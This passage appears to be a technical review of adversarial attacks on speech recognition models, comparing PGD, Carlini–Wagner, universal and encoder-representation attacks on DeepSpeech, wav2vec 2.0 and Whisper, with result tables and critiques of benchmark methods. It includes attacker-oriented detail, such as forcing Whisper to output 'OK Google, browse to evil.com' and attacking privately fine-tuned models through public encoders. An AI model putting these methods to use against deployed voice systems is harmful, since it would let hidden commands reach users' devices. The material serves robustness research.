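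Lu and colleagues measured how the length of the target sentence affects a universal perturbation, a single four-second sound meant to work on any recording. They let the sound be as loud as the audio format permits and played it before each recording. An encoder-decoder model then output "thank you" 99.9% of the time and "to be or not to be" 66.9% of the time. Adding "that is the question" to the longer phrase reduced success to 1.6%, and the attack never succeeded with a 26-word sentence.

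The type of recogniser mattered just as much. When the perturbation was mixed into the first four seconds of each recording, the encoder-decoder output "thank you" 98.7% of the time, the transducer 1.9% and the CTC model never. An encoder-decoder selects which parts of the audio to use for each token, and the perturbation made it use only the beginning, output the target and stop. The other two models process every frame, including those after the perturbation ends. Playing the perturbation before the speech raised the transducer's rate to 35.7%, perhaps because it put the decoder into a bad state before any speech arrived.

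The order reversed when Lu and colleagues ran an untargeted universal attack. The CTC model, which had best resisted attempts to make it output a chosen sentence, now had the highest WER at 106.1%, compared with 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for the encoder-decoder.

A high WER also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is lost. In one of their examples, inserted words raised the WER to 123%, but the attacked output still contained six of the 13 original words, including the closing "anything else he said".

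### From signal-to-noise ratio to a budget

When researchers specify a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), rearranging its definition gives the L2 budget:

ε₂ = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20)

Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contains 160,000 samples. Suppose its root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of the average squared sample, is 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its L2 norm is then 0.05 × √160,000 = 20. For 35 dB, the norm is divided by 10^1.75, or 56.2, which gives an L2 budget of 0.356.

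With an L∞ budget of ε∞, the perturbation has an L2 norm of ε∞√n if all n samples reach the limit. To guarantee the SNR, the attacker therefore divides the L2 budget by √n:

ε∞ = 0.356 / 400 = 0.00089

This equals the RMS amplitude divided by 56.2, so it doesn't depend on the clip's length. The actual SNR is higher if some samples change by less than ε, but usually not by much, because sign steps push many samples to the limit. If the changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, the SNR would be 4.8 dB above the guaranteed minimum.

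Not all papers convert this way. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), which introduced the robust_speech software package, uses the L2 formula above and sets L∞ budgets directly. Olivier and Raj's earlier paper, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), prints an L∞ budget equal to the recording's L2 norm divided by the SNR, without the √n. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the recording's peak amplitude by the SNR, but also gives fixed budgets for its experiments. The table applies each rule to the ten-second clip, using a peak amplitude of 0.5 and an SNR of 56.2, expressed as a ratio.

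| Rule for 35 dB | L∞ budget | SNR if every sample reaches the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMS amplitude / 56.2 | 0.00089 | 35 dB |
| Fixed value in Gao and colleagues | 0.002 | 28 dB |
| Peak amplitude / 56.2 | 0.0089 | 15 dB |
| L2 norm / 56.2, as printed in 2021 | 0.356 | −17 dB |

At −17 dB the noise would be seven times as large as the speech, so the printed formula is probably a mistake and not the one Olivier and Raj used.

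The disagreement affects published results on Whisper. Olivier and Raj equate ε = 0.005 with an average SNR of 38 dB, while Gao and colleagues equate ε = 0.0035 with 30 dB. The larger budget allows noise that is 3 dB louder, so its SNR should be 3 dB lower, but the reported figure is 8 dB higher. Both groups used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, so differences in speech loudness are unlikely to explain the 11 dB gap.

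If every sample reached the limit, the speech would need an RMS amplitude of about 0.40 to match the first label and 0.11 to match the second. A value of 0.40 looks more like the peak amplitude of a speech recording than its RMS amplitude.

Gao and colleagues also cut each transcript to the length of the correct one and cap WER at 100%, whereas Olivier and Raj report values as high as 115%. Their WERs therefore aren't directly comparable, even where the stated SNRs match.

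### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, 2018

Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could make a recogniser output almost any sentence. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. Their attack made the recogniser output the exact chosen transcript in all 1,000 cases.

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the best loss within it. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the result they wanted and looked for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

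minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, y′), with the peak of δ limited to τ

The constant c balances quietness against success. They began with a large τ and lowered it after each successful attack until they could find no solution. They replaced PGD's sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each audio sample to its past gradients, and ran it for up to 5,000 iterations. Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card. The peak limit τ works like PGD's clipping, but standard PGD has no size penalty and keeps its limit fixed.

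The perturbations averaged −31 dB, with 95% of them between −15 and −45 dB. These figures compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, so they are not SNRs. In the ten-second clip with a peak of 0.5, each sample can change by up to 0.014 at −31 dB. If every sample changed by that much, the SNR would be 11 dB, although a perturbation with only a few high peaks would have a much higher SNR. Olivier and Raj's 2021 paper nevertheless cites Carlini and Wagner's results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB.

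Carlini and Wagner made the perturbations quieter by changing the loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss keeps strengthening A, B and C although only the X needs to change. Their new loss used the alignment from a first successful attack and penalised a frame only while a wrong character scored higher than the target one. It also gave each character its own weight, because some are harder to produce. This lowered the perturbations' average peak from −31 to −38 dB, but the results were reliable only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match it.

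Each extra character in the target phrase required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier than forcing a phrase and took less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took an average of −20 dB. A little random noise was enough to destroy the target text in the basic adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner could make the examples withstand such noise by raising the perturbation by about 10 dB, or MP3 compression by raising it by about 15 dB.

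### PGD on a hybrid digit recogniser, 2020

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues ran targeted PGD on a small hybrid recogniser of spoken digits. Its network had two hidden layers of 100 units and distinguished 95 states. For each recording, they picked a random sequence of one to five digits, used forced alignment to assign a target state to every frame, and lowered the cross-entropy loss on those states.

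They compared an ordinary network with three designs that estimate their uncertainty, such as an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The output of all four matched the attacker's digits more closely as the budget rose to about 0.04, then levelled off. At budgets of 0.05 or more, word accuracy measured against the attacker's digits was between 0.4 and 0.7 for the three designs that estimate uncertainty and much higher for the ordinary network. The original digits were equally hard to recover from all four.

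Averaging gradients over several random draws weakened the attack, although researchers had found the opposite for comparable image classifiers. Däubener and colleagues therefore used a single draw per gradient. They suggest that averaging weakened the attack because the search after the network favours state sequences that are consistent over time. Part of the apparent robustness of the three designs may come from the difficulty of attacking an average of several networks.

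The study mainly proposed detecting attacks from the network's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many states. At a budget of 0.05, a randomly chosen adversarial example had a higher peak entropy than a randomly chosen clean recording about 99% of the time, even for the ordinary network. But PGD was not set up to keep the entropy low. An adaptive attacker could add entropy to the loss, so the 99% applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

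A digit recogniser is also far simpler than a general one, but Joshi, Kataria and colleagues later found that white-box attacks strongly affect a modern hybrid recogniser too (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, 2022).

### DeepSpeech 2, Espresso and a vocoder defence, 2021

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, compared DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, with an encoder-decoder model from the Espresso toolkit. They trained both on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and attacked 100 recordings. Their PGD attack started from the original recording and took seven steps, each one fifth of the perturbation budget, to try to make the model output a random sentence of similar length. The model almost never output that sentence, so they measured the word error rate (WER) against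 the correct transcript.

Without an attack, the WER was 10.9% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.4% for Espresso. Under attack it was as follows:

| Recogniser and attack | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSpeech 2, FGSM | 14.5% | 34.6% | 77.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSpeech 2, PGD | 15.2% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 111.5% |
| Espresso, FGSM | 4.7% | 10.2% | 65.3% | 108.0% |
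| Espresso, PGD | 4.7% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 97.3% |
| Espresso without label smoothing, FGSM | 4.4% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 99.3% |
| Espresso without label smoothing, PGD | 4.9% | 11.5% | 58.6% | 108.2% |

For the ten-second clip, a budget of 0.001 guarantees 34 dB and one of 0.01 guarantees 14 dB.

FGSM did almost three times as much damage as PGD on Espresso at 0.01, although PGD's many small steps should do at least as well as FGSM's single large one. Żelasko and colleagues traced this to label smoothing, which trains a model to put slightly less than full confidence in the correct token. When they retrained Espresso without label smoothing, PGD became the stronger attack.

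The comparison is an imperfect test of PGD because the attack lowered the loss on a random target sentence, while the table shows errors against the correct sentence. A perturbation can bring the transcript closer to the target without adding word errors. The attack also used very few steps (seven), and the 22.6% is only a lower bound on the WER that an attacker could cause.

To defend the recogniser, Żelasko and colleagues trained it on speech with random noise added and put a vocoder in front of it. A vocoder is a neural network that generates a new waveform from a spectrogram, and they hoped it would leave out the adversarial noise. For DeepSpeech 2 under PGD at 0.01, the noise training alone lowered WER from 97.5% to 87.5%, and adding the vocoder lowered it to 32.1%. But WER on clean recordings rose from 10.9% to 17.0%. With the same defences, Espresso's WER under attack fell from 22.6%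 to 7.4%.

In these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation without knowing about the vocoder. When Żelasko and colleagues also backpropagated through the vocoder, the WER for DeepSpeech 2 rose from 32.1% to 76.7%. This attack removed about four fifths of the vocoder's benefit in only seven steps.

The vocoder gave better protection against attacks that aimed for a chosen sentence. A longer psychoacoustic attack, which hides noise where people are least likely to hear it, made the undefended DeepSpeech 2 output text with a WER of only 5.1% against the attacker's sentence. With the vocoder as a defence, and included in the attack's gradient, that WER was 93.0%. The defended system's WER against the correct transcript was 97.6%, so the attacker could still make the output useless but couldn't make it match the chosen sentence.

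### The Armory baselines

Armory is a software toolkit for testing defences against adversarial attacks. Its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* lists results for DeepSpeech 2, with WER as a fraction instead of a percentage. Each PGD figure comes from 100 single-channel recordings, with no defence used.

| PGD attack | No attack | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
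| Towards a random sentence | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Both rows measure errors against the correct transcript. The untargeted attack raised WER from 0.10 to 0.46 at 20 dB, no higher than at 30 dB, although the budget was more than three times as large. Targeting a random sentence instead more than doubled the errors. The untargeted attack can raise the loss by making a few words of the correct transcript extremely unlikely, whereas matching a random sentence means changing nearly every word. The 0.46 therefore reflects the choice of loss more than the robustness of DeepSpeech 2, and untargeted PGD is not always the strongest way to cause errors in speech recognition.

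Armory also ran 500 steps of PGD with target sentences that reverse the meaning of the original, such as "he is a bad person" for "he is a good person". The outputs contradicted the original sentence 98% of the time at 20 dB and 53% at 40 dB, compared with 5% without an attack. WER is a poor measure of such an attack because one wrong word in a five-word sentence gives a WER of 20%, whether it reverses the meaning or is a harmless misspelling.

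## One implementation against many speech architectures, 2022–2025

By 2022 researchers had been running gradient attacks on speech recognisers for about five years, but most papers tested only one or two models. Armory's baselines cover DeepSpeech 2 alone. Żelasko and colleagues compared two recognisers that differed in architecture, loss function and label smoothing, and label smoothing alone had a large effect on one model's PGD results. Other papers attacked models that only had to pick one of ten spoken commands. Researchers could not determine from these results whether encoder-decoders were more robust than CTC models, or whether newer architectures were more robust than older ones.

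Olivier and Raj wrote the robust_speech package to run the same attack code against many models. It builds on SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit that supplies trained recognisers. They used the package to attack seven models in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022).

### Seven models and one set of attack settings

Two of the seven are encoder-decoders. One uses LSTMs, which process the frames in order and carry a memory from each frame to the next. The other uses Transformers, which relate any two frames directly. The developers had trained each encoder with a CTC loss alongside the decoder's cross-entropy, so Olivier and Raj could detach the encoders and run them as CTC recognisers. This gave them two more models, each with the same encoder weights as the encoder-decoder it came from.

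The other three models are versions of wav2vec 2.0. Its encoder first learns from unlabelled speech (self-supervised pretraining), then learns to transcribe from a smaller set of labelled recordings (fine-tuning). Two versions start from the same pretrained "base" encoder, one fine-tuned on 100 hours of labelled speech and the other on 960. The third is a larger network with its own pretraining.

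All seven models were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, and none used an external language model. The comparison is still not perfectly controlled, because some models output single characters and others use a vocabulary of 5,000 word pieces.

For PGD, Olivier and Raj used the standard LibriSpeech test set of 2,620 clean recordings and took 100 steps per recording. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 5,000 steps, so they ran it on only 100 recordings. For each one, they chose whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the correct transcript. They treated 20 dB as roughly the loudest noise that leaves speech easy to understand, and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible.

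Each attack used the same settings for every model, apart from the perturbation budget. This may test some models less thoroughly than others, since a number of steps that suits one architecture may be too small for another.

### Two attacks, two rankings

Olivier and Raj plotted each model's WER under untargeted PGD against the SNR. WERs differed widely between models, but the models ranked nearly the same under L2 and L∞ budgets. The only exception was the Transformer CTC model, which ranked better under L∞ attacks. Encoder-decoders had lower WERs than CTC models, and Transformers had lower WERs than LSTMs.

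The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the quietest perturbation that produces the target sentence. In its results, a low WER against the target and a high SNR both mean that the model was easy to attack:

| Model | WER without attack | WER against the target | Exact target | Average SNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 16.98% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM CTC | 6.15% | 4.63% | 91% | 23 dB |
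| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 0% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer CTC | 5.88% | 0% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 0% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 0% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.85% | 0% | 100% | 32 dB |

The LSTM encoder-decoder needed a perturbation 23 dB louder than the Transformer encoder-decoder did, or about 14 times as large, and the attack still failed on a third of the recordings. So the Transformers are harder to attack than the LSTMs with PGD but much easier with Carlini–Wagner. Olivier and Raj call this difference hard to explain.

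The attacks' different goals may partly explain the results. Untargeted PGD only has to make the transcript wrong, while Carlini–Wagner has to control every word. An LSTM could be easy to push into errors but hard to force into a chosen transcript. Similarly, the CTC model in Lu and colleagues' universal attacks never produced the chosen sentence but had the highest WER when the attack was untargeted. LSTMs also pass gradients through a long chain of time steps, which may make it difficult to coordinate changes across a whole sentence.

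The Carlini–Wagner results cast doubt on the PGD ranking. A perturbation that makes a Transformer output an unrelated sentence of similar length gives a WER of around 100% against the correct transcript. At an SNR of 37 dB, it is quiet enough to fit within a PGD budget of 30 dB. If PGD measures a much lower WER at 30 dB, it has missed perturbations that Carlini–Wagner found. For the LSTMs, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations are too loud to fit within a 30 dB budget, so PGD gives the better estimate there.

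Transformers' lower WER under PGD is therefore weak evidence that they are more robust. A fairer ranking would use the more damaging of the two attacks for each recording, as the 2019 guidelines advise for images. Running PGD towards a random sentence would also help, since that change alone more than doubled DeepSpeech 2's errors in Armory's tests.

### Do encoder-decoders hide their gradients?

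Olivier and Raj suggest that depth may explain the lower WERs of encoder-decoders. An encoder-decoder is deeper than its encoder alone, and depth can obscure gradients, so PGD may be failing to find effective perturbations. They point out that Carlini–Wagner, which handles difficult optimisation problems well, succeeded on every recording with the Transformer encoder-decoder.

That success shows that adversarial examples exist but doesn't settle why encoder-decoders do better. The Carlini–Wagner attack also needed louder noise for each encoder-decoder than for its CTC encoder, by 3 dB for the Transformers and 9 dB for the LSTMs. Both attacks rank the two models in each pair the same way, which is consistent with encoder-decoders being somewhat more robust.

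In another experiment from the same study, Olivier and Raj computed PGD perturbations on the LSTM CTC model at 25 dB and tested them on the LSTM encoder-decoder, which shares its encoder. The encoder-decoder's WER rose to 121%. Anyone who has the encoder-decoder's weights, including the CTC output layer, can run this attack. If PGD through the decoder does less damage at 25 dB, the difference is a failure of the attack, not evidence that the model is robust. Attackers should therefore try the CTC loss on any encoder-decoder that has one.

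Depth aside, the decoder may also hamper PGD because it can often predict the next word from the correct earlier words that the attacker feeds it, with little help from the audio. For example, "Once upon a" makes "time" likely even if the perturbation has ruined the sound of the word.

### Attacks without gradients

A gradient-free attack can reveal whether misleading gradients have weakened PGD. Olivier and Raj tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly updates a population of perturbations, favouring those that raise the loss on the correct transcript. They ran it for 2,000 iterations with a perturbation limit equivalent to an average SNR of 20 dB. WER rose to 25.5% for the LSTM encoder-decoder and 21.6% for the Transformer one, but only to 11.1% for wav2vec 2.0 large.

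These increases are too small to make the genetic attack a useful check. On the LSTM encoder-decoder, perturbations made for a completely different model raised WER to 23.5% at the same SNR, without querying the model under attack. An attack that does so little better than transferred perturbations could easily miss adversarial examples that PGD also fails to find. The genetic algorithm was originally designed to force a model to output one of ten command words, which is a far smaller search problem than forcing a full sentence.

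The Kenansville attack uses neither gradients nor the model's output. It removes the frequency components with the least power, on the theory that recognisers depend on faint high-frequency detail more than people do. Olivier and Raj found that it had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB, while at lower SNRs listeners could easily hear the change. Armory's tests of DeepSpeech 2 on 1,000 recordings gave similar results. WER rose from 10% to 11% at 30 dB and to 27% at 20 dB, compared with 46% for untargeted PGD at 20 dB.

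The attack's inventors had reported better results, but they measured distortion differently and used other recordings. Olivier and Raj listened to the published examples and found that the original speech was of lower quality than LibriSpeech, so the attack may work best on audio that is already hard for a recogniser to transcribe.

### Attacking the representation

Self-supervised models allow an attack that needs no transcript. Wav2vec 2.0's pretrained encoder turns a recording x into a sequence of vectors, c(x), which the fine-tuned model later uses to predict text. Olivier and Raj replaced the transcription loss in L∞ PGD with the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original recordings:

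maximise ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Schlarmann's group used the same idea on images when retraining CLIP. With this loss, the attack needs a random start. The gradient is 2Jᵀ(c(x + δ) − c(x)), where J contains the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the audio samples. At δ = 0 the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero and an attack that started from the original recording would never move.

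They ran 500 steps against the pretrained base encoder, before any fine-tuning, and tested the perturbations on all seven recognisers:

| Recogniser | No attack | 30 dB | 20 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 6.89% | 23.48% |
| LSTM CTC | 6.15% | 7.91% | 23.23% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 4.13% | 8.43% |
| Transformer CTC | 5.88% | 6.31% | 12.85% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 28.64% | 82.28% |
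| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 48.79% | 96.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.85% | 3.40% | 9.95% |

The attack badly degraded only the two models built on the attacked encoder. Fine-tuning did not change them enough to protect them, and the one fine-tuned on 960 hours of labelled speech did worse than the one fine-tuned on 100. A company that fine-tunes a public speech encoder and keeps the result private is therefore still exposed to an attacker who downloads the original, even if the attacker has neither the company's model nor a transcript of the recording.

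### Transfer between the seven models

Olivier and Raj also computed ordinary PGD and Carlini–Wagner perturbations on one recogniser and tested them on another. The PGD perturbations had an SNR of 25 dB. For PGD, the table gives the WER against the correct transcript, so a high value means that the attack transferred. For Carlini–Wagner, it gives the WER against the target sentence, so a low value means that the attack transferred.

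| Computed on | Tested on | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84.4% | 61.1% |
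| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37.5% | 62.7% |

A shared encoder was enough for untargeted PGD to transfer, but not for targeted PGD to transfer between the two LSTM models. Targeted perturbations partly transferred between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models. The WER against the attacker's chosen sentence was 48%, so roughly half the words were correct and few recordings would have produced the exact sentence.

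The last row shows that shared weights don't fully explain the transfer. The large model differs from the base model in size and starting weights, yet its targeted perturbations transferred about as well as those from the 100-hour base model. Olivier and Raj conclude that the wav2vec 2.0 architecture and its pretraining contribute. Seven pairs of models are too few to separate those two causes, but Olivier and two co-authors later tested more models and pointed to self-supervised pretraining.

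### Speech Robust Bench

Olivier and Raj next tested Whisper. Raj also worked on *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test that reuses robust_speech's PGD code. It covers 114 kinds of interference, most of them ordinary, such as background noise, echo, speed changes and music. The models tested include Whisper, Nvidia's Canary (an encoder-decoder) and Parakeet (in CTC and transducer versions), and HuBERT, a self-supervised model similar to wav2vec 2.0.

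PGD computed a separate perturbation for each recording under L2 budgets of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. For each model, Shah and colleagues subtracted WER on clean speech from WER under attack, then averaged the differences over the four budgets and two English test sets, LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM (TED talks). An average of 50 points could come from a 50-point increase at every budget, or from no increase at 40 and 30 dB and complete failure at 20 and 10 dB, where the perturbations are louder.

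The score for ordinary interference is the extra errors divided by an estimate of how much the interference lowers sound quality, so failures on nearly clean audio count for more. The first column below is therefore on a different scale from the others, and only the models' rankings can be compared across columns.

| Model | Ordinary interference | PGD, average | PGD, LibriSpeech | PGD, TED talks | Universal perturbation |
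| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet transducer, 1.1B | 15.0 | 69.1 | – | – | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1B | 15.9 | 71.2 | – | – | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 | – | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
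| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 |

On average, wav2vec 2.0 large performs worst of the nine models under ordinary interference and best under PGD. Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to adversarial attacks, and that the models that handle ordinary noise best are mediocre against such attacks.

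### The TED talks

The conclusion about wav2vec depends almost entirely on the TED talks. On LibriSpeech, Whisper large and wav2vec 2.0 large are nearly level, at 43.6 and 44.3 points. Canary's average of 61.7 includes only LibriSpeech results, so the fair comparison is with wav2vec's LibriSpeech figure of 44.3, not its overall average of 31.1.

The models' ranking under ordinary interference also predicts their ranking under PGD better when both use only LibriSpeech results. The rank correlation between the two (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) is about −0.3 across the nine models in the table, and 0.5 across the seven with LibriSpeech attack results. With so few models neither value means much, but the second doesn't support the idea that models more resistant to noise are less resistant to PGD.

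Shah and colleagues noticed that most wav2vec models resist PGD far better on TED talks than on audiobooks, though they don't explain why. Wav2vec 2.0 large makes more errors on the talks even without an attack, with a clean WER of 16.5% compared with 3.0% on the LibriSpeech audiobooks. White noise did about the same harm on both, with normalised scores of 24.7 and 28.2, but the attacks were much weaker on the talks, with PGD falling from 44.3 points to 17.9 and the universal perturbation from 29.0 to 4.2.

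That pattern looks more like a problem with the attack than robustness in the model. The format of the transcripts may be the cause. If a model can output only capital letters and the transcripts are in lower case, an attack that doesn't convert them computes its loss on the wrong labels. Printing the loss before and after the attack on a few recordings would test this guess.

### Architecture and size

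Shah and colleagues found that CTC models resist adversarial attacks better than encoder-decoders, the opposite of the 2022 PGD result. The 2022 study compared models that shared an encoder and training data. In Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the CTC group is mostly wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, which benefit from the odd TED results, while the encoder-decoder group includes small Whisper models that did very badly.

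The benchmark's closest equivalent to the 2022 comparison is its pair of 1.1-billion-parameter Parakeet models, which had the same amount of training data. The CTC version lost 71.2 points under PGD and the transducer lost 69.1. Within that family, at least, the choice between CTC and a transducer made hardly any difference.

Counting insertions in WER also puts encoder-decoders at a disadvantage, because they can keep generating text that nobody said. On Spanish audiobooks, PGD raised Whisper tiny's WER from 23.3% to 293%. Since only insertions can take WER past 100%, the model inserted at least 193 words for every 100 in the correct transcript. A recogniser that got every word wrong without adding any would have a much lower WER of 100%, but its output would be no more useful.

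Subtracting a model's word error rate (WER) on clean audio from its WER under attack makes inaccurate models look more robust than they are. In Spanish, the WER of Meta's multilingual MMS model rose 53.8 points, from 15.7% to 69.5%, while Whisper large's rose 65.0 points, from 5.8% to 70.8%. MMS had the smaller increase because it started with a higher WER, but the two models were almost equally inaccurate under attack.

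Larger models generally did better under PGD. On LibriSpeech, the attack added 96.7 points for Whisper base, which has 74 million parameters, 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large, which has 1.55 billion. HuBERT was an exception, with 50.0 points added for the large version and 54.4 for the extra-large one. The larger Whisper models may really be more robust, but they are also deeper, and Olivier and Raj had already suspected that depth weakens PGD. The benchmark has no second attack on individual recordings, such as Carlini–Wagner, that could distinguish between the two explanations.

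### One perturbation for every recording

The benchmark's attack builds a universal perturbation from a set of development recordings, 500 for LibriSpeech. It goes through them one at a time, and when the current perturbation changes a recording's transcript too little, it takes signed gradient steps to raise the loss on that recording. It then adds the result to the shared perturbation and clips the sum to the budget. The attack repeats the whole pass until the perturbation causes errors on enough recordings or a limit is reached. Shah and colleagues then added the finished perturbation to the test recordings at each of the four SNRs.

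The universal perturbations did much less damage than PGD did on individual recordings, and the models' vulnerability ranking changed again. Whisper base, the model in the table most vulnerable to PGD, lost only 2.7 points, while wav2vec 2.0 large, the least vulnerable to PGD, lost 16.6, the largest loss of the nine models.

Shah and colleagues suggest that smaller Whisper models limit the spread of universal perturbations better than larger ones, but their figures don't follow model size closely. Averaged over both test sets, the losses were 11.9 points for tiny, 2.7 for base, 5.3 for small, 3.7 for medium and 6.2 for large.

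Results for a single model vary just as erratically between test sets. Whisper tiny lost 22.5 points on LibriSpeech and 1.3 on TED talks, while its English-only version, which is the same size, lost 9.4 and 51.7 respectively. MMS lost nothing on TED talks, even though the loudest perturbation should have been about a third as large as the speech. The search for a damaging perturbation probably succeeded in some cases and failed in others. The 51.7-point loss is therefore solid evidence that a universal perturbation can cripple that model, but the losses near zero may only reflect a failed search.

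## Attacks on Whisper models, 2022–2026

OpenAI built Whisper to cope with recordings of almost any kind. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, in English and 96 other languages. Radford and colleagues trained the original models without added noise or other data augmentation, and relied on the variety of the recordings to make them robust.

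Whisper handled ordinary noise well. In the benchmark by Shah and colleagues, where a lower score is better, Whisper large scored 3.1 for environmental noise and 2.9 for white noise. Wav2vec 2.0 large, trained on 960 hours of speech, scored 19.0 and 26.0.

Such training is less obviously useful against PGD. It lowers the average loss over a dataset of about 80 million half-minute segments, while an attacker looks for the worst change to a single recording. For a ten-second clip, there are 2^160,000 ways just to choose which samples to raise and which to lower, and ordinary recordings are very unlikely to contain the few patterns that do the most harm. Varied training could still help indirectly, for example by teaching the model to ignore faint sounds that carry no speech.

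### Untargeted PGD, 2022

Olivier and Raj ran untargeted PGD on Whisper in 2022, using 75 LibriSpeech recordings and 200 steps for each. At 35 dB, the attack raised the WER of Whisper large from 1.6% to 45.3%. The base model was much weaker, since its WER had already reached 80.4% at 40 dB, where the noise is only a little over half as large. (The paper's text gives the louder setting as 30 dB where its table has 35, so comparisons with other studies at that level need some care.)

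LibriSpeech recordings average about 20 words, so the 75 recordings contain roughly 1,500 words. Whisper large's errors therefore rose from about 24 to about 680. The sample is large enough to show an increase this big, though too small to distinguish two models whose error rates differ by a few percentage points.

Olivier and Raj examined the effect of Whisper's extra training data by running the same tests on a SpeechBrain Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. Whisper was trained on about 700 times as much speech. It made fewer errors than the Transformer under white noise, but Whisper models of similar size to the Transformer did no better under PGD.

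Shah and colleagues likewise found that the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness across all their models. On LibriSpeech, PGD did almost equal damage to Whisper large and wav2vec 2.0 large, again despite about a 700-fold difference in training speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites as an established finding that robustness under natural conditions does not automatically carry over to adversarial noise.

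All these WERs are lower bounds on what an attack could cause. Whisper is therefore certainly vulnerable, but it is less certain that it is *no more robust* than a LibriSpeech model, since a better attack might raise either figure. The earlier Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every recording with SpeechBrain's Transformer encoder-decoder, so that model has little robustness and Whisper cannot be much less robust than it.

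Shah and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations on LibriSpeech raised Whisper large's WER significantly more for women than for men. This surprised them because the attack does not target any specific part of the frequency spectrum. But PGD follows the gradient, which need not be equally strong at all frequencies. If the model relies on different frequencies for higher and lower voices, the attack could easily affect the two groups differently.

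### Forcing a chosen sentence

Olivier and Raj used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They report that perturbations between 35 and 45 dB were enough for their attacks, including this one. They had to double the weight of the first token in the loss.

The first token of an attacker's target phrase is harder to force than later ones because of Whisper's decoder, which Radford and colleagues describe as a language model conditioned on audio. After "OK", "Google" is a natural continuation even if the audio still sounds like the original speech. The first token has no earlier words to support it, so the perturbation alone has to outweigh the real speech.

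Suppose the target has ten tokens, and the attack has raised the probability of each of the last nine to 0.95 but the first to only 0.05. In actual use, Whisper then begins with the word the speaker really said, and the transcript may be completely unchanged, even though the average loss of 0.35 per token makes the attack look nearly successful. Giving the first token extra weight devotes more of the perturbation to changing that token, on which all the later ones depend.

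### Attacking the language detector

The decoder of a multilingual Whisper model outputs two markers before any words. The first marks the language, chosen from 99, and the second marks the task, either transcription or translation into English. The rest of the output depends on these markers.

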